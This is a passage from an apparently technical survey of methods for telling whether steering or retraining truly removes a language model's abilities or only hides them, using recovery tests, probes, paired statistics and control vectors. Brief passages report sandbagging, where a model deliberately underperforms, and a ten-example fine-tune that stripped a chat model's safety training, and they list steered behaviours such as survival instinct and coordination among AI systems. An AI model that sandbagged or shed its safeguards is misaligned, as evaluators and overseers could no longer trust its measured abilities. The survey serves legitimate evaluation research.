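Likelihood scoring can also miss damage. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that the model scores each candidate answer in a single forward step but generates a written answer one token at a time. Letter scoring uses only the model's predictions at the first position of the reply. Cloze scoring uses its predictions at several positions, but at each one the program supplies the earlier words of the option, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

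Errors that are rare at any one step can ruin a long solution without showing up in a likelihood score. If steering causes a mistake in 2% of steps, and the model never corrects one, only about 67% of 20-step solutions will be free of mistakes. The intervention may also differ between likelihood scoring and text generation. In the NormBank tests, Gao and colleagues added the vector only once, at the last position of the prompt, rather than at every new token. A steering study that reports only MMLU letter scores can't rule out damage to longer answers, so it also needs a test with written answers, such as Raj's secondary tests on GSM8K.

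The scoring methods answer different questions.

| Scoring method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Letters in one order | Which letter does the model favor immediately after the prompt? |
| Letters averaged over rotations | Which of the listed options does the model favor, apart from a constant preference for a letter? |
| Cloze | Which answer text is the most likely continuation of the question? |
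| Written answer | Does the model reach the right answer and state it? |

Suppose steering lowers written accuracy but not the averaged letter score, and answer extraction is working. Then the model can still pick out the right options, and the problem arises while it writes. This inference is most reliable for factual questions. If a problem needs several steps of working, even the base model may be unable to answer it with a single letter, which leaves the letter score little room to fall.

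## Tests of whether the ability can be recovered

Rescoring saved outputs can reveal a scoring artifact, but telling recoverable loss from capability loss requires running the model again. The table lists six ways to do this, ordered from the smallest change to the largest, with the expected result of each on a question where the steered model's answer was marked wrong.

| Test | Scoring artifact | Recoverable loss | Capability loss | Run on steered models? |
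|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer again in a fixed form | Right | Usually wrong, since there is no new working | Wrong | Proposal |
| Have the unmodified model read the reasoning | Right | Right only if the written working is sound | Wrong | A close variant |
| Steer only the reasoning or only the final answer | Right when the final answer is unsteered | Right when the harmful stage is unsteered | Same as for recoverable loss | Yes |
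| Add worked examples or sample several times | Right | Often right | Wrong | Proposal |
| Look for the answer in the activations with a probe | Right answer ranks first | Right answer often ranks first | Either result | Proposal |
| Retrain on a few examples | Right | Usually right | Right if the ability was hidden, wrong if it is gone | Proposal |

Only restating, worked examples and repeated sampling require the model to answer correctly by itself while fully steered, so only these tests can show that a loss is recoverable. The other tests help locate the failure. A probe might find the right answer in a model that gets the question wrong however it is phrased, and that would still be a capability loss.

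### Asking for the answer again

With the vector still active, researchers can also send the forced-answer follow-up used for missing answers even when the response is complete. A model that wrote "Thirteen packs will do nicely" should then write "Answer: 13". A model that wrote only "Answer: 12" will probably repeat it, because the request leaves no room to work through the problem. The follow-up should catch cases like the correct but badly formatted arithmetic answers in *Angular Steering*.

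When asked to restate its answer, the model may solve the problem again instead. To rule this out, researchers can count a recovery only if the first response already contained the restated answer. The request can also look like a hint that the answer was wrong, and a model steered toward sycophancy might then drop a correct answer. Researchers should therefore send the request after every response from both models, not just after failures, and also count the answers that change from right to wrong.

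### Letting the unmodified model read the reasoning

In one test, the researcher removes the final answer from the steered response, switches off the steering vector and prompts the original model for the answer that the remaining text supports. If the steered model calculated 12.5 packs and rounded up, but then answered 12, the original model should answer 13. If the steered model miscalculated 14.5 packs, the original model should follow that error and answer 15.

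*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) comes close to this test. When steering made an answer wrong, GPT-5-mini judged whether the written reasoning contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from the premises. If the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them, the model had ignored correct reasoning that a reader could still use. If a premise was false and the answer did follow, the model had made up support for the steered answer, and a reader who followed the reasoning would repeat the mistake. GPT-5-mini only classified the reasoning and did not recover an answer from it.

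*Thought Branches* (2025) used a more detailed design to study hints instead of steering. It selected 40 MMLU questions where a hint made the model more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, it took one response that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the opening sentences of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers. Repeating this with longer openings shows how the answer shifts as more of the reasoning is included. With steered reasoning, the same procedure could find the sentence where a solution goes wrong.

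The main danger is that the reader solves the problem itself. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) relies on cases where a model reaches the right answer despite an altered step in its reasoning. Two controls measure whether the reader is solving the problem. One is to corrupt the reasoning, for example by changing 12.5 to 14.5. A reader that still answers 13 did the division itself. The other is to cut the reasoning off before it determines the answer.

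If the reader solves a share s of the questions without the help of complete reasoning, and answers a share o correctly with it, the share q in which the reasoning really supplied the answer is roughly

$$q=\frac{o-s}{1-s}.$$

If the reader gets 40 of 100 missed questions right from the full reasoning and 30 from the shortened version, q is about 14%, not 40%. The formula assumes that the reader is equally good at the questions it needs help with and those it doesn't. It also underestimates q if the shortened reasoning already contains the decisive step.

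### Steering only part of the response

One test steers the model during its reasoning but not during its final answer. If the answer is correct, the vector was probably disturbing the answer's wording or layout. If it is wrong, the damage arises during the reasoning. The test can't distinguish recoverable loss from capability loss, because switching the vector off may repair either.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, steered models either from the first token or only after 5,000 tokens. They derived their steering vector from points in the reasoning where the model reported high or low confidence in its answer. Adding the vector made three 32-billion-parameter models settle on an answer sooner.

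| Model | AIME, unsteered | AIME, steered from the start | AIME, steered after 5,000 tokens | Average change on five benchmarks, start / delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 80.8% | 75.8% | 79.2% | −2.3 / −0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.7% | 70.0% | 70.8% | −0.4 / +0.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 63.3% | 60.8% | 58.3% | −1.2 / −0.7 points |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that too much confidence early on spoils steps where the model should have reconsidered. The Olmo result fits this but is weak evidence. AIME has 30 problems and each model answered them four times, so the 5-point loss amounts to six responses. The distilled model did worse on AIME with the delay than without it. A delay also reduces the amount of steering, and a response that ends within 5,000 tokens receives none. To separate timing from amount, researchers could steer the same number of tokens early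 in one run and late in another.

Other experiments also suggest that the early stages matter. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with vectors meant to improve its reasoning. Steering an early phase often had more effect than steering a later one, perhaps because more of the solution remained. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steering only the hidden reasoning of Qwen3-4B changed its choices about risks and losses much as steering the whole response did, but that experiment measured preferences, not correct answers.

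*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) separates the stages more cleanly. A vision-language model first gathered evidence about a hazard and then reasoned from it to a rating. Steering only the evidence gathering raised the share of "Red" cases the model recognized by 0.459, while steering only the reasoning, with identical evidence text, raised it by a nonsignificant 0.027.

Switching the steering vector off before the final answer does not remove all of its influence, because the model still uses the intermediate results it stored while processing the steered reasoning. An unmodified model given the same text avoids this by processing it afresh. If the unmodified model finds the right answer but the steered model with its vector switched off does not, the harm may come from the stored results rather than the text.

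Researchers can also undo the effect of steering on one component while still applying the steering vector. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) did this with the queries of certain attention heads, which determine where in the story the heads attend. Resetting the queries to their unsteered values partly reversed the shift in the answers, and the reversal was significantly larger than in matched controls.

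### Worked examples and repeated sampling

Worked examples show the steered model what a complete answer looks like. For the pen question, the prompt might include four solved problems, each with a line of working and a final "Answer:" line. Improvement suggests that the model had the ability but was not using it. But if the examples are also division problems, they may teach the method. A useful control uses the same layout for an unrelated subject, such as the ages of kings, so that the examples show the format without teaching the rounding step.

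The wording of the question matters too, especially after training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) studied models trained to forget certain facts. When questions used the same wording as in training, many of the models seemed never to have learned the facts, but they still showed knowledge of them when the questions were paraphrased. Researchers testing a style-trained model should therefore vary the question as well as the answer format.

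Repeated sampling gives the steered model several attempts at the same prompt. If it answers correctly with probability p each time, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will give at least one right answer in 20 attempts 88% of the time. But a model guessing among four options would be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time, so a single success on a multiple-choice question is almost no evidence that the model still has the ability. The result is more informative if the test uses open questions, takes a majority vote and gives the base model the same number of attempts.

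### Looking for the answer in the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a linear probe predicted whether a proposed answer to a factual question was correct. They measured knowledge of a question q as the share of pairs in which a correct answer a scores higher than an incorrect answer ã:

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right].$$

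Ω is the set of all such pairs, and S is the score, which can come from the probe or from the model's output probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers clearly better than any score based on the model's outputs.

One study tested three unsteered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, using a probe trained on other questions. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. Repeated sampling can therefore miss knowledge that a probe finds.

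Unsteered models also have a gap between the probe's score and the output-based score, so showing that steering caused a gap requires comparing its size before and after steering. Suppose the probe's score is 0.85 for the base model and 0.84 for the steered one, while the output-based score falls from 0.75 to 0.55. The probe can still read the information, but steering has made the model worse at using it.

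The layer also matters. If steering adds αv at some layer, a linear probe with weights w at that same layer gives two candidate answers the score difference

$$w\cdot(h_a+\alpha v)-w\cdot(h_{\tilde a}+\alpha v)=w\cdot(h_a-h_{\tilde a}).$$

The steering vector cancels out, so the ranking is the same as in the base model, however badly steering disrupts later layers. The test can measure the effect of steering only if the probe uses one of those later layers.

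A probe can succeed by learning what correct answers tend to look like. Training the same kind of probe on a model with random weights shows how accurate a probe can be from such surface cues alone. A more basic limit is that the probe only has to recognize a supplied answer, while the model has to produce one. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information in a model's activations need not affect what the model writes.

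Two studies tried to use what probes found to improve models' answers, with different results. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), researchers trained probes to detect false answers in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, then steered along the direction each probe had found. This corrected no false answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. The directions may accompany errors without causing them, or the steering may have been too crude. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports higher accuracy after adjusting models so that their answers agreed better with what probes found.

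### Retraining on a few examples

Brief retraining is most useful after style training. It is less useful under steering, because setting α to zero already shows what the unchanged weights can do. Retraining with the vector switched on would show that the model can learn to work around the vector, not that it could solve the problems before retraining.

Retraining a model to see whether it still has an ability may teach it the ability anew. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reduces this risk by retraining on some facts and testing on others. It divides the retrained model's accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy returned close to its original level, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information.

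That ratio can still look high if a newcomer learns quickly. A stricter measure also subtracts the accuracy of a model that never had the ability:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{never}}},$$

where each A is accuracy after the same retraining. If the altered model reaches 68%, the original 80% and the newcomer 60%, the simple ratio is 85% but the stricter one is 40%. The newcomer matters more for skills than for isolated facts, because practice on some division problems helps with others, while learning one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's.

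The choice of retraining text can also serve as a control. In *BLUR* (2025), retraining on barely relevant text raised scores on supposedly forgotten material, and more relevant text raised them further. Even meaningless filler text had a slight effect. An improvement from text that doesn't contain the missing knowledge is better evidence that the model still had it than an improvement from text that does.

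### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a trained model can fail at a task while retaining the knowledge it needs. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about those people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

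To test whether the old facts were gone, they retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies taken during those 150 steps and 96% for the copy taken at the end of the new training. The details about each person were random, so retraining on half of the questions could hardly have taught the model the answers to the other half. But half of the old questions is a lot of retraining data, so this experiment doesn't show that a few examples would have been enough to recover the facts.

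In a test of safety training, ten examples that gave Llama 2 7B Chat the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99%. The identity change is close to a persona intervention, but the recovery is weaker evidence of retained ability, because the ten refusals demonstrated the behavior being tested. A model without safety training might learn it from them just as quickly.

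Their formal definition compares three models. Let M_A be the model that knows the old task, M_B the same model after training on a new task, and M_A′ the model after further training on material that shares no knowledge with either task. With L for the average loss on the old task, forgetting is spurious if

$$L(M_B)\gg L(M_A)\quad\text{and}\quad L(M_{A'})=L(M_A).$$

The equality is stricter than the experiment, since a recovery to 96% is not complete.

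### What hides the knowledge

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism by training a small model on two groups of invented people, with each group's details drawn from a separate half of the possible answers. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though the new training included none of that group's facts, and later declined slowly.

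At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of the first group's facts. But for 86% of the facts in that group, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half. Most of the errors occurred because an answer from the other half ranked higher.

Palit and colleagues split the change in the activation h for each old fact a into two parts:

$$h_a(t)-h_a(0)=\Delta\bar h(t)+\varepsilon_a(t).$$

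The change in the model's output scores has two parts. The first is a shift common to all the old facts, which favors the new answers but keeps the old facts distinct from one another. The second is a drift specific to each fact, which gradually erodes it. Removing the common shift from the scores eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, whose recall of facts it had known fell from 87% to 28%. Removing the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix raised recall to 77%. Removing a random direction of the same size left it at 28%, so the improvement depended on which direction was removed. Removing the largest direction also lowered accuracy on the new facts, and the experiment covers only one pretrained model.

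Steering also pushes many activations in the same direction, so it might hide answers in a similar way. This is only an analogy, because later layers can turn the same push into different errors on different questions.

### Superficial and essential forgetting

*SEFE* (Chen, Cong et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In superficial forgetting, a model trained on a new task answers old questions in the new task's style. For example, after learning to locate objects in images, it may answer a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box. In essential forgetting, the format is right but the content is wrong.

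Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, a model with about 7 billion parameters that processes images and text, on eight tasks in turn. Its average accuracy at the end was 41.59%. Rewriting 20% of the training data in other answer styles raised this to 47.88%, and protecting the weights that had changed most in earlier tasks raised it to 58.57%. They attribute the first gain mainly to less superficial forgetting and the second to less essential forgetting.

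Answer style mattered most when all the weights were retrained. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, was then 2.95% with the original data and 74.50% with varied styles. Guessing a letter would have scored far above 2.95%, so the original score must mostly reflect answers in the wrong form. But varied styles prevent a loss during training rather than restore ability to a model that has already lost it. The rewritten data may also have helped the model retain the content.

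A judge model can't always distinguish capability loss from format drift. If a model responds to a multiple-choice question with box coordinates, the response gives the judge no evidence of whether the model could have answered correctly. The failure isn't a scoring artifact either, because the response contains no correct answer for the scoring program to fail to detect.

### How the definitions differ

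*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) offers another definition, based on thresholds. Forgetting is "true" if the model's internal representations of the old task have changed by more than 0.3. It is spurious if they have changed less and a score for the first word of the answer is below 0.7.

| Definition | What decides the case |
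|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether performance returns after training on other material |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the answer has the expected format |
| Palit and colleagues | Whether old facts moved together or apart inside the model |
| Wang | Whether measurements cross fixed thresholds |

These criteria can classify the same answer differently. If a style-trained model answers "Answer: 12" to the pen question because it skips its working, the error is essential forgetting under Chen and colleagues' definition, since the format is right but the content is wrong. The same error is spurious forgetting under Zheng and colleagues' definition if brief retraining on unrelated problems restores the working. Wang's threshold is also hard to reconcile with the results of Palit and colleagues, who found that a large shift in the representations can leave most of the knowledge intact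 if all the facts move together.

### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

A recovery that passes its controls shows that the ability, or at least the information, was there, but a failed attempt shows only that the method used did not bring it out. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports several attempts to undo sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its real ability. Steering along a probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the accuracy, which on its own would have suggested that almost all of the ability was gone. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into simpler components, recovered at most 25%, and adding a suffix to the prompt recovered 83%.

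A failed recovery test is stronger evidence of capability loss when the test usually succeeds on abilities known to be present. Researchers can measure this success rate by telling the unmodified model to answer as briefly as the steered one, which hides some abilities without removing them, and then trying to recover the lost answers. Suppose hidden and missing ability are equally likely beforehand, and a test never succeeds when the ability is missing. If the test recovers 83% of hidden answers, a failure lowers the probability that the ability is merely hidden from 50% to about 15%. If it recovers only 5%, the probability falls only to about 49%. Failures on several tests strengthen the case for capability loss, but less than these figures suggest if the tests tend to fail on the same questions.

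## Paired comparisons, bounds and control interventions

Before running recovery tests, researchers need to know how many of a steered model's answers are actually wrong, and whether the increase over the base model is larger than chance would produce. The results from the invented benchmark of 1,000 questions don't establish either. Recorded accuracy fell from 70% to 56% under steering, but the program could not extract an answer from 20 of the base model's responses and 200 of the steered model's.

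### Bounds for unparsed answers

Researchers can narrow the possibilities without reading any of these responses. A model's accuracy is lowest if all its unparsed answers are wrong and highest if all are right. With r for the share of responses parsed and a for the accuracy among them,

$$ra \;\le\; \text{accuracy of content} \;\le\; ra+(1-r).$$

This puts the base model between 70% and 72% and the steered model between 56% and 76%. The largest possible loss is 16 points (56 − 72), if the steered model is at its minimum and the base model at its maximum. The largest possible gain is 6 points (76 − 70), in the opposite case. Comparing minimum with minimum and maximum with maximum would give a range of −14 to +4, which is too narrow because the two models may leave out the final line on different kinds of question. The bounds also assume that the parsed answers were scored correctly.

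*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to Charles Manski. The approach needs no assumption about why data are missing, but the resulting range can be too wide to be useful. Excluding the unparsed answers gives a single figure, a drop of 1.4 points, but assumes they are as accurate as the parsed ones. Under the weaker assumption that unparsed answers are no more accurate than parsed ones, the change lies between −15.4 and 0 points, which rules out an improvement. This assumption fails if a model leaves out the final line mainly on easy questions.

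The unmodified condition can also have more unparsed answers than the modified ones. In *AMEL* (2026), which tests how earlier messages affect models' yes-or-no judgments, 7.09% of 84,088 responses had no usable label. The rate was 9.71% in the baseline condition and between 6.29% and 7.38% in the others. Two models produced about two thirds of the responses without a usable label, often by writing that the answer "depends on" something.

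Reading the responses gives a measurement instead of bounds. Suppose a researcher reads all 220 responses in the invented benchmark and finds that 14 of the base model's 20 and 120 of the steered model's 200 are correct.

| | Base model | Steered model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unparsed answers wrong | 70% | 56% | −14 points |
| All unparsed answers right | 72% | 76% | +4 points |
| Unparsed answers labelled by hand | 71.4% | 68.0% | −3.4 points |

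Of the recorded 14-point drop, 10.6 points were a scoring artifact and 3.4 came from wrong answers. Excluding the unparsed answers would have understated the loss because the steered model got 60% of them right, compared with 70% of its parsed answers.

### Flips and McNemar's test

The steered model gave 34 fewer correct answers than the base model. That is the net result of flips in both directions.

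| | Steered model right | Steered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 624 | 90 |
| Base model wrong | 56 | 230 |

If steering had no effect on accuracy, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, so 146 flips should split roughly 73 to 73. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split departs from this. With b for the flips from right to wrong and c for those from wrong to right,

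$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(90-56)^2}{146}\approx 7.9 .$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce a value of at least 7.9 only about 0.5% of the time. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 7.5 here.

The flips also determine the precision of the estimate. For N questions, the standard error of the change is

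$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} ,$$

or 1.2 points in the example, so the 95% interval runs from −5.8 to −1.0 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give −7.4 to +0.6 and miss the loss. The paired comparison is more precise because the 854 questions on which the models had the same result add no noise to the difference.

Equal scores can hide many flips. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they still differed on individual questions.

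Some scores flip without any intervention. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command and found that 1.3% of its scores flipped. Changes of hardware or software that should make no difference flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Random sampling flips many more, and they chose a fairly low temperature of 0.3 so that about 20% of the scores on one benchmark would flip. The total of 146 flips in the example is therefore weak evidence of an effect, and their uneven split is the better evidence. Steering may not have caused all 90 losses, since the base model might have missed some of those questions on a second run.

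A significance test can show that a score dropped, but not why. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 39 points below the original, with a p-value of practically zero, and Kübler and colleagues traced the drop to a probable bug in the software that ran the model. They also left a mathematics test out of this comparison because a parsing mismatch had pushed even the original model's score close to zero. McNemar's test on uncorrected scores may only show that the parser fails more often on one model.

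### Why "no significant drop" does not show preservation

Suppose the team had used only 200 questions and found 18 flips from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. The measured loss would be 3.5 points, almost the same as before, but McNemar's statistic would be 1.7, well short of significance. The 95% interval would run from about −8.8 to +1.8 points, so a paper could truthfully report no significant drop even though its data were consistent with a loss of nearly 9 points. With enough questions, even a small drop can be significant. Kübler and colleagues found a significant drop of only 0.3 points on 20,282 questions.

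To show that an intervention preserves accuracy, researchers need a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept as unimportant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting it before seeing the data and tying it to a practical requirement. With m for the margin and the change measured as steered minus base accuracy, the steered model passes if

$$\text{change}-1.96\,\text{SE} > -m .$$

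In the full example, the lower end of the interval is −5.8 points, so the steered model fails the test with a margin of 5 points. The data don't prove that its loss exceeds 5 points, however. With a margin of 1 point, the whole interval lies beyond the margin, so the data show that the loss is too large.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models the same puzzles in English and Korean and found significant differences of up to 4.8 points in four models, all within its 10-point margin. Few people would accept a 10-point loss in a deployed assistant, so the verdict depends heavily on the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) preregistered a margin of 2 points. *PRISM* (2026), which steers models that call software tools, adopted a 7-point margin after its main results were known and labels that analysis exploratory. Researchers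 who don't want to defend a particular margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the pen benchmark, that margin is 5.8 points.

A small margin requires many questions. If the steered model has no real loss and a share p of the answers flips, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p}{m^2}.$$

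At the example's flip rate of 14.6%, a 2-point margin requires nearly 2,900 questions, more than twice as many as the GSM8K test set contains. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions required.

Question difficulty affects the number of questions needed only by changing the flip rate. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* calculates that, at flip rates typical of compressed models, a 2-point margin needs 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on the harder GPQA. These figures use a 90% interval and are slightly optimistic. They give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss, but only about a 60% chance of passing the two-sided equivalence test the paper recommends, which must also rule out an equal gain. None of the 16 published equivalence claims it audited had stated a margin in advance.

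### Choosing a steering strength within a loss budget

Raj used a margin when choosing the steering strength. The experiment steered seven behaviors up and down in four models, giving 56 combinations. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

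For each behavior, Raj first picked the layer where steering had the most effect, without looking at capability scores. The next step was to measure accuracy at each strength on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), with about 1,400 to 1,500 questions from each. Raj resampled the paired results 10,000 times to obtain a lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy. A strength α was allowed under a budget ε only if the worst of the three bounds stayed within it:

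$$\min_{k}\;\text{LCB}_{95}\left[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\right]\ge-\varepsilon .$$

Here ΔA is the change in accuracy on benchmark k. Raj chose the allowed strength with the largest behavioral effect, or zero if none helped, then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the lower bound on its behavioral effect was above zero and all three benchmarks again stayed within the budget.

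| Budget | Combinations with nonzero steering | Survived on new data | Share of those steered | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioral effects held up well on new data, averaging 0.124 compared with 0.125 on the data used for selection (on a scale where 1 is certainty). Accuracy held up less well at the strictest budget, where 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioral effect but only 9 stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks.

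A setting can fail the 1-point budget without lowering accuracy by more than 1 point. If steering flips 10% of 1,500 answers without changing accuracy, the 95% interval still extends about 1.6 points below zero, so a harmless setting would usually fail. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect this uncertainty. Choosing the strongest setting that passes also lowers the survival rate, because it favors settings close to the limit, including some that passed by luck and are less likely to pass on new questions. A team therefore shouldn't report the score from the data it used to choose the strength.

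### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

None of the three protected benchmarks requires a long written solution. Raj also tested 64 GSM8K problems at the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, and accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63% on Wikipedia articles. Both losses tended to be larger when steering was stronger relative to the model's usual activations.

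The GSM8K confidence interval supported a decrease in only 14 of the 56 combinations. The other 42 aren't evidence that performance was preserved, because the test had only 64 problems. Each problem changes the score by 1.6 points, and if steering flipped 20% of the answers, the interval would extend about 11 points to either side. The average is more informative, but it is less precise than 56 independent tests would make it, because all the combinations used the same problems. Raj scored the answers with a flexible numerical rule and doesn't report how many were unparsed or cut off, so it is unclear how much of the 10-point drop comes from wrong answers.

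Raj found a different problem in free generation by giving the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the responses from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered.

| Behavior | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended when steered in either direction. Nobody compared these ratings with human ones. In Llama 3.1 alone, some steered responses did not finish within the 4,096-token limit. This happened for 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered the model away from refusal and for 5 of 24 when he steered it toward hallucination. Raj removed these 12 prompts and their matching responses from the comparison, so the table leaves out the clearest failures.

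### What each control vector isolates

If the loss is real, it may come from pushing the model toward a particular behavior, or any push of similar size might have caused it. Control vectors help distinguish between these explanations.

| Control | What it holds constant | What it suggests if accuracy falls just as far |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal norm (length) | The size of the push | Any push of this size does the damage |
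| Vector built from shuffled labels | The examples and the method of construction | The intended behavior is probably not the cause |
| Random vector matched for off-target output change | How far predictions shift on unrelated prompts | The damage follows from general disruption |
| The same vector reversed | The size and axis of the push | The damage doesn't depend on which way the behavior moves |

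Raj compared each of the 109 distinct steering settings with 20 control vectors of each of the first three kinds. The real vectors had an average behavioral effect of 0.124, while all three controls averaged close to zero. These comparisons show that the behavioral effect depends on the learned direction, but they can't explain the loss on GSM8K, because Raj didn't run the capability benchmarks with the control vectors. A team investigating a score drop needs to run those benchmarks with control vectors too.

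Equal norm is a weak control because a model can be much more sensitive to a push in one direction than in another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched vectors by their effect on the model's output. They measured the average change in the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts,

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right],$$

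where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For every vector, they adjusted the strength until κ was close to 0.1. Even then, random vectors produced an average of 26.5% of the effect of a real anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B. A comparison with the unsteered model alone would have credited that quarter to the vector's meaning.

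A control vector made from shuffled labels can closely resemble the real vector. Researchers make one by swapping the positive and negative examples in about half the pairs, chosen at random, before averaging. The differences between the pairs should then mostly cancel, but what remains often lies along the original direction, and scaling the vector back to full strength amplifies it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had similarities above 0.8. Using more pairs doesn't remove the problem. If shuffled vectors also lower a benchmark score, these results are a reason to check how closely each one resembles the real vector before blaming the method of construction.

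A control can also change the question instead of the vector. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases the vector improved the score when the user was wrong, which looks like less sycophancy. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the model seems to have become more likely to disagree whether or not the user was right. The score when the user was right stayed within a preset margin of 0.10 in only one case.

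Persona prompts and style training need equivalent controls, such as an irrelevant prompt of the same length or a model trained on the same conversations in a cold style.

### Strength sweeps and comparison at equal coherence

Testing an intervention at only one strength can make it look harmless or ruinous. In a strength sweep, researchers repeat the benchmark over a range of strengths, which can also help distinguish the causes of a drop in score. If the parse rate falls sharply at some strength while the content of the answers stays as accurate as before, the vector has probably changed the layout. Content accuracy that starts to fall while the answers are still short and well formatted suggests damage to the reasoning.

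Yang and colleagues tested up to 14 strengths per method and plotted side effects against the strength of the intended behavior, so methods can be compared at the same behavioral effect instead of the same α. They also reversed the vectors by using negative strengths. The small MMLU gains that some vectors gave Gemma-2-2B at low strength then disappeared or became losses, whereas a general benefit of small perturbations would have appeared in both directions.

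Another option is to compare methods at equal coherence. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a language model rate each response's coherence. They searched for steering strengths that brought the average rating close to 80 out of 100, then estimated how strongly the responses showed the intended trait at exactly 80. They repeated this at the coherence level that prompting achieved.

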